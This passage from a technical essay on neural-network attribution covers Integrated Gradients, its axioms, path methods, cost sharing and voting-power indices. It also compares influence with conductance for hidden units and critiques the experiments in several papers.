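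and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt=\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep they can get, and that have a derivative at almost every point of the line.

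Networks built from ReLUs meet the condition on steepness, but the line from baseline to input can run along a kink, where the gradient is undefined, as with max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Software can return either (0, 1) or (1, 0) as the attributions there. Both add up to the correct total of 1, so checking the total would not reveal that implementation invariance has failed.

Sundararajan and colleagues also say that completeness implies sensitivity(a), a claim that Lundstrom and colleagues qualify. The implication holds for Integrated Gradients because, when only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) gives every other feature zero, so that feature receives the whole change in output. It does not hold for every complete method. A rule that always gives the whole change to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature nothing even when only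 the second differs from the baseline.

### Paths and cost sharing

The proof of completeness works for other routes from the baseline to the input. If γ(t) is a smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, the corresponding path method is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(f)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Every path gives the same total attribution but may divide it differently between the inputs. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The slope for x₁ is x₂, so the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas fill a square of area 1, which the straight line cuts in half. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ runs along the bottom edge and up the right-hand side, so it attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

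Path methods come from the economics of cost sharing. In that setting, f(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x₁, …, x_n of several participants, the baseline is zero demand, and each attribution is one participant's bill. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is the Aumann–Shapley method, in which each participant pays the Aumann–Shapley price times the quantity they demand. Completeness means that the bills add up to the total cost.

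The Shapley–Shubik method, from the same literature, applies the Shapley value to features. It switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages the attributions over the paths given by every possible order. It can disagree sharply with Integrated Gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Under Shapley–Shubik, the output rises only when the second feature switches, so that feature gets the whole output, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half.

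Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They prefer Integrated Gradients partly because it takes less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them on one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspect that images with some pixels switched on and others still at the baseline may be very different from anything in the training data.

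### The gap in the uniqueness proof

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is unique using two claims, neither of which holds as stated. They first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem concerns a different class of functions. Friedman's cost functions are continuously differentiable, equal zero at zero demand and never fall when demand rises, and his cost shares are never negative. But a network's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, ReLUs can make it non-differentiable at some points, and its attributions have to be negative in some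 cases. Friedman's theorem also allows averages of path methods, such as Shapley–Shubik, as long as every path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

Once attributions can be negative, paths that turn back satisfy the axioms too. For the function x₁x₂, one such path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x₁ to 2, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ back to 1. Raising x₁ has no effect because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ adds 2 to the output, and lowering x₁ subtracts 1. The attributions are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to the correct total of 1. No average of monotone paths can give x₁ a negative attribution here, because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

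Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if f never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. They prove that, for continuously differentiable networks, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

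Their proof turns the network into a cost function. They change coordinates so that every feature rises from zero. The slopes of f between the baseline and the input are bounded below, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and linearity lets them subtract the linear function afterward. They extend the result to ReLU networks for paths that don't run along kinks.

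The new axiom is reasonable for input features, but it also excludes some useful paths. Conductance, for example, follows a hidden unit's value as the input moves along its line, and that value can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of paths of some kind.

### Why symmetry is not enough

Lerma and Lucas found the problem with the other claim. Symmetry preservation applies only if two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. In that case, they prove that a strictly monotone path preserves symmetry only if it keeps the two features equal all the way. In other cases the axiom places no restriction on the path. A simple example is

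$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+(x_i-x'_i)\,t^{\,1+|x_i-x'_i|}$$

Features with the same start and end values move together, so this path preserves symmetry, but it bends because features with different distances to cover move at different paces. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the path is (t², 3t⁴) and the attributions are 1 and 2, whereas the straight line gives 1.5 to each. Lerma and Lucas print a different curve, whose first coordinate is 4t² − 3t. This dips below zero before rising, so the curve is not monotone between these two points, although they say it is. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

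Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's unit or zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The bent path violates this axiom. If we measure x₁ in units a third as large, its value becomes 3 instead of 1. Both features are then equally far from their baselines, and the attributions change to 1.5 each. Integrated Gradients is the only method that uses a single monotone path, preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance.

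### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

That result is one of four characterizations in the paper, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn released as a preprint in 2023 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025.

| Central idea | Assumptions that together leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
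| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | Linearity, a fixed rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations |

If a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. Suppose a score equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75. Shapley–Shubik gives 0.5 to each, because whichever feature changes from zero first produces the whole rise. Proportionality is natural if the features are dollars that two people put into a shared fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning.

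Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes. Suppose the slope of f for feature i is no larger than the slope of g for feature j at any point in the box between the baseline and the input. The attribution per unit of change must then be no larger either:

$$\frac{A_i(f)}{x_i-x'_i}\le\frac{A_j(g)}{x_j-x'_j}$$

A feature that does not change gets zero attribution. If two features have equal slopes everywhere, applying the axiom in both directions gives them the same attribution per unit of change, which implies proportionality. This characterization is the closest to Internal Influence, because the attribution per unit of change in Integrated Gradients is the average slope along the line, which is an influence. The version in the table covers smooth functions. ReLU networks require either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a form of this axiom that compares small finite steps instead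 of derivatives.

Monomials are products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients splits the attribution in proportion to the exponents, giving x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101. Shapley–Shubik gives each a half. The characterization assumes the proportional split for every monomial and also assumes that as Taylor approximations approach a function, their attributions approach the function's. This is close to assuming the answer, because the functions the characterization covers are all limits of sums of monomials. They don't include ReLU networks, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if smooth curves replace the ReLUs and gradually sharpen, the attributions converge to those of the ReLU network, provided the line from the baseline to the input doesn't run along a kink.

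*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that each characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is true of the one based on symmetry, which considers only single-path methods, but the other three consider attribution methods in general and derive the straight line from the axioms. All four take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and treat the more specialised axioms as a guide to the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable.

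### Which axioms the three methods meet

The following table covers the signed versions of the three methods, treats SmoothGrad as an exact average, and leaves out inputs and lines that lie on kinks.

| Axiom | Saliency Map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | No | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
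| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | No |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | No | Yes | No |
| Affine scale invariance | No | Yes | No |
| Linear agreement | Yes | No | Yes |

The saturating score shows that Saliency Maps fail sensitivity(a). SmoothGrad passes that test but fails for f(x) = (x − 1)² with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline. At a noisy copy 1 + ε the slope is 2ε, and since the noise has a mean of zero, SmoothGrad's average slope is zero at every noise level. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline still gives zero. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1, which gives −1, the change in the output from baseline to input.

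Published maps that use absolute values also break linearity, because f and −f have the same map instead of opposite ones. With a finite number of noisy copies, SmoothGrad preserves symmetry only approximately, because two matching pixels receive different noise.

Internal Influence can satisfy sensitivity(a) with a suitable distribution of interest, though Leino and colleagues claim this only when the distribution specifies the baseline. An even distribution along the line from the baseline to the input works, because the average slope times the distance equals the change in output. A distribution that merely includes the baseline can fail. For example, the function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at both ends, so a distribution with only those two points gives an influence of zero.

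### The case for completeness

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) argues that measures without completeness can mislead. In its example, a network computes a hidden value y = −x and outputs it unchanged. As the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to −1. The hidden unit's influence is +1 for every distribution of interest. Since the unit is alone in its layer, Dhamdhere and colleagues expect its score to be −1, which is what conductance gives. They call the disagreement in sign "highly undesirable" and report that wrong signs also occur in a real network that classifies review sentiment.

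The numbers in this example are correct, so the dispute is about whether the score of a layer's only unit should equal the change in output, as completeness requires when applied to that layer. Leino and colleagues see no reason to accept this requirement for influence. Increasing y increases the output at a rate of 1. The output fell because y fell from 0 to −1, and multiplying the rate by this change gives −1.

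Another reason not to require completeness of influence is that influences can have different units. In the house-price model, adding 3 per unit of floor area to 20 per bathroom gives a meaningless number that would change if we measured the area in different units. The attributions, by contrast, are all amounts of money, so we can meaningfully add them and compare the total with the price.

Dhamdhere and colleagues are right, however, that readers often misread such scores. Someone who sees +1 next to a hidden unit, under the heading "importance for this prediction", will probably conclude that the unit raised the output, but in the example it lowered the output relative to the baseline. Although influence correctly describes the slope, it is the wrong measure for that reader.

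Completeness is also limited because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. The path that overshoots x₁ gives attributions of −1 and 2, which add up to the correct total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) warns that a complete method can give misleading individual scores, with a large positive attribution for one feature offset by a large negative one for another. It proposes a stricter axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which it describes as completeness of absolute attributions.

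But attributions can also cancel because inputs have opposing effects. For the function x₁ − x₂, going from (0, 0) to (3, 2), every path method attributes 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The absolute values add up to 5, although the output rises by only 1. Taken literally, the stricter axiom would rule out these attributions, even though they are the obvious ones for a linear function. Theorems also show that complete and linear methods can fail to reveal how a network behaves.

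Even some methods derived from Integrated Gradients do not satisfy ordinary completeness. The method in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) accumulates attributions over several paths. The attributions from each path add up to the change in output, but the accumulated attributions do not.

### The argument from voting power

Leino and colleagues add that completeness doesn't always hold even in cooperative game theory. They cite Straffin's chapter *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988), which compares two measures of a voter's power.

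A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that they complete the majority when voters declare their support for a bill in random order. With three voters and a majority of two, the second voter in each order completes the majority, so each voter has an index of 1/3. The indices always add up to 1 because exactly one voter completes the majority in every order. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter's choice decides the result when all the others vote by tossing a coin. With three voters, this happens when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 1/2 for each voter, so the indices add up to 1.5.

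Straffin's theorems interpret both indices as the probability of casting a critical vote, as *Straffin meets Condorcet* explains. The three voters show how this works. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their probabilities of voting yes. The probability that the bill passes, and its derivative for voter 1, are

$$f=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_1}=p_2+p_3-2p_2p_3$$

The derivative is the probability that voters 2 and 3 disagree. If all the voters share one probability p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the derivative is 2p − 2p² and its average is 1/3, the Shapley–Shubik index. If each voter's probability is drawn separately, its average is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, the Banzhaf index.

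Both indices are therefore averaged gradients of the same function. As a shared probability rises from 0 to 1, it traces the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Each voter's coordinate changes by 1 along this line, so the Shapley–Shubik index equals Integrated Gradients on it. The Banzhaf index is the influence over a distribution that fills the whole cube. Which index fits depends on whether the voters' opinions are correlated. Leech shows in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* that the Shapley–Shubik index requires stronger assumptions about voting probabilities. According to *Straffin meets Condorcet*, a single shared probability is a poor model of correlated voting.

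This comparison supports the view that influence and attribution measure different things more strongly than it supports the claim that attribution can do without completeness. Leino and colleagues describe both power indices as attribution measures, but the Banzhaf index is a probability of being decisive, not a share of a total. If a measure is meant to divide a total, its values still have to add up to that total.

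### Matching the measure to the question

Completeness matters when people treat attributions as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who asks which features account for the difference from a standard premium needs amounts that add up to that difference. They also found that, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Percentages like these are meaningful only if the attributions have a fixed total.

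Influence is the better choice for questions about what would happen if a unit's value increased a little. An engineer might ask which hidden units push a network towards "sports car" rather than "convertible" across a thousand photographs. That question involves no baseline and no total to divide, and the engineer wants to know the sign of the slope. Leino and colleagues suspect that influence and attribution have complementary uses, but leave the question of where each is more effective to future work.

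Neither measure is a reliable guide to a third kind of question, whether removing a feature would change the output. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the gradient and Integrated Gradients both give x₂ a value of zero, yet setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Finding this out requires changing the feature and running the network again.

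## Crediting hidden units: influence compared with conductance

Integrated Gradients moves every pixel in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. The hidden units don't move in straight lines, because the lower layers are nonlinear. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed conductance for this situation. It follows the values a hidden unit takes as the input moves along its line, and adds up the effect of each small change on the output.

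### From the input line to the hidden layer

Let x(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) be a point on the line, and let z_j(t) be the value of hidden unit j there. In a short step, z_j changes slightly and the output responds at the rate ∂g/∂z_j. Adding up all the steps gives the unit's conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x(t))\big)\,\frac{dz_j}{dt}\,dt$$

The conductances of a layer add up to the change in the output. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

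$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x(t))=\sum_j\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{dt}$$

Integrating the left side gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the conductances.

Dhamdhere and colleagues start from a finer quantity, the part of input i's attribution that passes through unit j:

$$\text{Cond}_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

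Summing over the hidden units gives the Integrated Gradients attribution of input i, and summing over the inputs gives the conductance of unit j. The earlier network, with z₁ = ReLU(x₁), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and g = 3 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2) − z₂, illustrates both sums. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer ReLU is off for the first 40%, so the average slope of g is 1.8 with respect to z₁ and 0.8 with respect to z₂.

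| | Through z₁ | Through z₂ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Conductance | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7 |

The finer quantity is slow to compute for a whole layer, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut for the total. Each x_i − x′_i is the rate at which input i moves along the line, so the chain rule gives

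$$\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}=\frac{dz_j}{dt}$$

The sum over inputs disappears, leaving the formula for Cond_j above. That formula is a path method applied to the hidden layer along the curve that the hidden values trace. Shrikumar and colleagues call their implementation Neuron Integrated Gradients. It runs the network at n points on the input line, multiplies each unit's slope by the change in its value since the previous point, and adds up the products. One backward pass per point covers the whole layer, but the result has no breakdown by input.

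### Three answers for x cubed

Conductance is easy to confuse with two other quantities. Suppose f(x) = x³ is computed as g = z₁z₂, with hidden values z₁ = x and z₂ = x². As x goes from 0 to 1, the output and both hidden values also rise from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | z₁ | z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients on a straight line between the hidden values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
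| Influence averaged over the input line, times the change in activation | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Conductance divides the rise between z₁ and z₂ by multiplying the output's slope with respect to each unit by the rate at which that unit changes, then integrating as x goes from 0 to 1. For z₁, the slope is z₂ = t² and the rate is 1, so its conductance is the integral of t², or 1/3. For z₂, the slope is z₁ = t and the rate is 2t, so its conductance is the integral of 2t², or 2/3.

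The straight hidden line treats z₁ and z₂ as if they were inputs that rise together, so each gets half the credit. This split describes g alone, regardless of how the lower layers produce the hidden values. Halfway along, the line reaches (0.5, 0.5), a state that no input produces because z₂ is always the square of z₁. In a deep network, the later layers may respond to such a state in ways unrelated to their behavior on real inputs.

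Influence gives the average sensitivity of the output to each unit, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying it by the change in activation gives what the unit would contribute if that sensitivity stayed at its average. This misses a sixth of the output here because z₂ moves fastest near the end, where the output is most sensitive to it. Conductance averages the product of sensitivity and speed, whereas the last row of the table multiplies their averages. The two agree when a unit moves at a constant speed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a similar condition for a 2024 technique that it considers nearly identical to conductance: the approximation is reasonable if the unit's steps are of roughly constant size. It calls conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply Integrated Gradients inside a network.

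Dhamdhere and colleagues confuse two of the three methods in their 2019 version. They describe applying Integrated Gradients to the hidden layer as if it were the input, but credit this method to Shrikumar and colleagues, whose method follows the curve traced by the hidden activations and equals conductance.

The same version has a good argument against the straight hidden line. If z₁ depends only on x₁ and z₂ only on x₂, each hidden unit should receive the same credit as its input. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partition consistency. Suppose f = x₁x₂ goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so that each input gets a half. Let z₁ = x₁², z₂ = x₂ and g = √z₁ · z₂, which is the same function. On the straight hidden line, z₁ gets 1/3 and z₂ gets 2/3. (The paper prints 2/3 for z₁ because it drops a factor of one half, but the argument still holds.) Conductance gives each hidden unit a half. Dhamdhere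 and colleagues prove that no single hidden path chosen without regard to the lower layers can satisfy partition consistency for every network. They don't prove that conductance is the only measure that satisfies it, and they say that uniqueness would need another axiom.

### The cases against influence

Influence can have the opposite sign to the change in output, as in the earlier example where a hidden unit computes −x. Dhamdhere and colleagues report the same problem in a network that scores the sentiment of reviews. They removed its 256 filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern at different positions) one at a time and recorded how much the score changed. Across 100 sentences, the correlation between influence and these changes averaged −0.43. They trace the negative sign to a factor that influence leaves out. This factor comes from the numbers representing each word and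 was mostly negative in this network.

The paper's other two examples are meant to show flaws in gradient times activation. In one, a hidden unit with a value of 2 feeds the saturating score from the earlier sections (the paper prints "max" where it needs "min"). Gradient times activation gives the unit zero credit, while conductance gives it the score's whole rise of 1. Influence averaged over the line also gives it 1 if we multiply by the change in activation.

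The remaining example doesn't work as printed. It evaluates max(y − 1, 0) at y = 1 − ε, for a small positive ε, and uses a slope of 1, but the slope there is 0. The problem it is meant to show does occur at y = 1 + ε, where gradient times activation gives 1 + ε but the output is only ε.

### Experiments on filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures of filter importance in two kinds of experiment. In the removal experiments, they switched off filters and measured the drop in the network's score. In the selection experiments, they used each measure to choose the most important filters for a set of classes, then trained a new linear classifier only on those filters. For images, they averaged over four sets of five ImageNet labels. For text, they sorted 2,831 questions into five types by the kind of answer required. Influence here means the average slope along the line from the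 baseline to the input.

| Score | Correlation with removal: images | Correlation with removal: reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters: images | Accuracy with 20 filters: images | Accuracy with 5 filters: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% | 54.2% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% | 80.6% |
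| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% | 86.6% |

Conductance outperforms influence in every column. In the image network, switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change the prediction. Switching off the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images.

The removal experiments are a hard test for influence, because switching off a filter removes its whole activation and influence ignores the activation's size. Gradient times activation includes it and scores highest, even though it uses only the gradient at the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues call that result an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient with a larger step. But the same reasoning suggests that influence did badly mainly because it isn't multiplied by the activation. They didn't test influence times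 the change in activation, which would have been a fairer comparison. The 2019 version of their paper omits the removal experiments.

The selection experiments don't have this problem, but they measure how useful filters are to a new classifier. That classifier can benefit from a filter's information about a class even if the original network never uses that information. The advantage of conductance is also largest when few filters are allowed. With 20 filters on the questions, all four scores led to accuracies between 91% and 94%.

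Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether conductances predict the effect of removing many units at once. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from their values for a black image and reset them to those values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. Completeness guarantees a match only if the whole layer is reset. Neuron Integrated Gradients had almost the same average error as the plain gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, which passes back ratios of changes, had an error 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the next. It also took 15 seconds instead of 564, but it does not satisfy implementation invariance.

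### Credit for one region of a map

Breaking conductance down by input can show which hidden units contribute to one part of a heatmap. For the sentence "this is not good", Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters whose conductance came from the words "not good". Lundstrom and colleagues extend this to any region S of an image by summing Cond_ij over the pixels i in S. To avoid computing every derivative separately, they move only the pixels in S by a small step at each point on the line and measure how the hidden values change.

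They tried this with ResNet-152, an image network, on a photograph of two traffic lights. They drew a box around the right-hand light, ranked the units of a convolutional layer by their credit for the box, and set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the Integrated Gradients map shifted to the left-hand light. When they instead zeroed the top 1% ranked by total conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the map became scattered.

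This is the expected result if the ranking found units specific to the right-hand light. But both the ranking and the map that confirmed it came from Integrated Gradients, so the two are not independent. The evidence from accuracy is mixed. Removing units with high average conductance quickly ruined the network's accuracy in a convolutional layer, but in the second-to-last layer the order of removal made little difference.

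### Does coordinate independence favour the straight line?

Some researchers prefer to integrate along a straight line in the hidden layer. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses Integrated Gradients on a straight line from zero to a layer's activations to measure how strongly each feature in that layer affects each feature in the next. *Interpretability*, a forum post from Apollo Research, the organisation behind that work, calls Integrated Gradients only a "decent" method, but argues that no other method meets a certain list of five axioms once the user has chosen a baseline.

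A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. If we rotate the axes until the first one points along this vector, all other components are zero. The post therefore requires the first component to receive the whole attribution and the others none. It adds this axiom to implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b).

According to the post, Friedman's theorem on cost sharing implies that only averages over monotone paths satisfy those four axioms. The post then uses a function that falls off on either side of the straight line, such as u·exp(−cv²) with c positive, where u measures distance along the line and v measures distance to the side. Any monotone path that strays from the line gives some sideways direction a positive attribution. No monotone path gives a negative one that could cancel it, so only the straight line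 is left.

As the previous section explained, Friedman's theorem doesn't cover networks, and the axiom that repairs it excludes some of the paths that conductance follows.

The post's axiom about axes is also weaker than its proof requires. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features on one at a time, satisfies the axiom as worded. In the rotated axes, only one component differs from the baseline, so that component gets all the credit whatever the order of switching. Any monotone path method that chooses its path anew in the rotated axes also satisfies the axiom. To exclude these methods, the post has to assume that the path remains the same curve in space when the axes are rotated.

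That assumption allows a shorter argument for the straight line, at least for methods that use a single path. Suppose the path depends only on its two end points. Reversing every direction perpendicular to the line between them doesn't move either end point, so it can't move the path. But it moves every point that isn't on the line, so the path must lie on the line.

This argument doesn't apply to conductance, because its path also depends on the lower layers. Let z₁ = x, z₂ = x(1 − x) and g = z₁z₂, with x going from 0 to 1. The hidden values start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 0), so the final activation vector points along the first axis and z₂ gets no credit under the axiom. Conductance gives 1/6 to z₁ and −1/6 to z₂, because z₂ rises while z₁ is small and falls while z₁ is large. The post's reasoning is that a component that isn't active can't influence anything. The component z₂ is inactive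 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the network produces z₂ = 0.25.

The disagreement is about whether credit within a layer should depend on the layers below it, as partition consistency requires. The post's argument holds only if it should not. Conductance is better for tracing how an output built up as an image brightened, but a user who only wants to compare two hidden states may reasonably find it odd to credit a unit that has the same value in both.

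The premise that a hidden layer has no preferred axes is also doubtful. It is plausible where the next step is just a weighted sum, but a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes before it changes what the network computes. Using a straight-line path doesn't make individual attributions independent of the axes either. In the x-cubed example, the attributions are 1/2 and 1/2 in the original axes, but 1 and 0 after rotating the axes so that the first points towards (1, 1).

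Integrated Gradients between neighbouring layers can often be calculated without an integral. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the constants in each layer as extra inputs and use zero as the baseline, so scaling all the inputs of a ReLU layer scales its outputs by the same factor. The gradient is then constant along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, and Integrated Gradients reduces to gradient times activation.

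Apollo Research acknowledges that it has no principled way to pick the baseline. If each layer's baseline is its average activation over a dataset, the attributions may not add up from one layer to the next, because passing one layer's average through the network generally doesn't produce the next layer's average. Conductance avoids this mismatch because a single baseline input determines the baseline activations in every layer.

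## What influence on hidden units has shown in experiments

Leino and colleagues tested influence on VGG16 a few months before Dhamdhere and colleagues compared influence with conductance. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, whose units each depend on a patch of the picture, followed by three fully connected layers, whose units depend on the whole picture. The main measurements come from the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units.

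### Switching off units in VGG16

In one experiment, the researchers ranked these units by their influence on the score of the predicted class. They set the units to zero one by one, starting with the most influential, and recorded how far the score fell. They did the same with pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients. The pictures came from five randomly selected ImageNet classes.

Leino and colleagues ranked the features of each picture either by scores for that picture alone or by average scores over its class. For hidden units, the class ranking made the score fall almost as fast as the individual ranking. The gap between the two rankings was larger for pixels. The score also fell faster for units than for pixels. They conclude that the influential units represent concepts that recur across a class.

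The comparison between units and pixels is weak evidence for this because it uses the same percentage of each. One per cent of the layer is 41 units, each of which can depend on the whole picture, while one per cent of a 224 by 224 picture is about 500 pixels, and blacking those out may leave every object recognisable.

The gap between the two rankings of units may also be small simply because the network is nearly linear above the slice. If it were exactly linear there, a unit's slope would be the same for every picture, so the individual and class rankings would be identical whether or not the units detected anything that recurs. VGG16 is much closer to linear above this layer than above the pixels, because only one more layer of ReLUs and the softmax separate the units' outputs from the class score, compared with 15 layers of ReLUs for the pixels. Leino and colleagues did not measure how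 much the slopes vary between pictures, so we can't tell how much near-linearity contributes to the result. Repeating the test on whole feature maps in a lower layer would help, because more of the network's non-linear steps lie above it.

The steep fall in the score under the class ranking is better evidence for shared concepts than the small gap is, because near-linearity does not explain it. A steep fall requires the top-ranked units to be active on most of the class's pictures. If the score is 5z₁ + z₂, for example, z₁ ranks first, but switching it off changes nothing for a picture where z₁ is already zero.

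### Experts built from a few units

Leino and colleagues then tested whether a few units are enough to recognise a class. They averaged each unit's influence on the class score over the class's pictures, and kept the α units with the most positive influence and the β units with the most negative. They set all other units in the layer to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting network, which they call an expert, only decides whether a picture belongs to that class. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation.

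The table gives recall, the share of a class's pictures that each classifier recognised. Precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that were correct, was 1.0 in every case.

| Class | Full network | Influence-based expert | Activation-based expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
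| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Average recall was 0.46 for the full network, 0.81 for the influence-based experts and 0.57 for the activation-based ones. Activation-based experts needed at least half of the layer's units to match the full network, and their recall was zero when they kept only about 1%.

For one randomly selected class, Leino and colleagues also published results for every combination of α and β they tried. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The full layer had an F1 of 0.685. With no negative-influence units, F1 was 0.76 for 16 positive-influence units and 0.84 for 32. Adding more positive-influence units then lowered F1, to 0.65 with 256 of them, probably because no remaining units reduced the class score on pictures of other classes. The best F1, 0.944, came from 512 units of each kind, together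 a quarter of the layer.

These gains over the full network are probably overstated. The researchers chose the unit counts that gave the best recall, and they mention no separate set of pictures for making that choice. Removing units that support other classes also makes a "chainsaw" answer more likely, so recall can rise for that reason alone. Lowering the score needed for a "chainsaw" answer in the full network might have had a similar effect, but the paper doesn't test this.

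The comparison between influence and activation is fairer, since the researchers reported the best recall for both. It is evidence that influence is a better guide than activation to which units matter for a class, at least for five classes in one layer of one network. It doesn't show that influence is the best guide available, and conductance did better in the later experiments on filters.

### Paths through a language model

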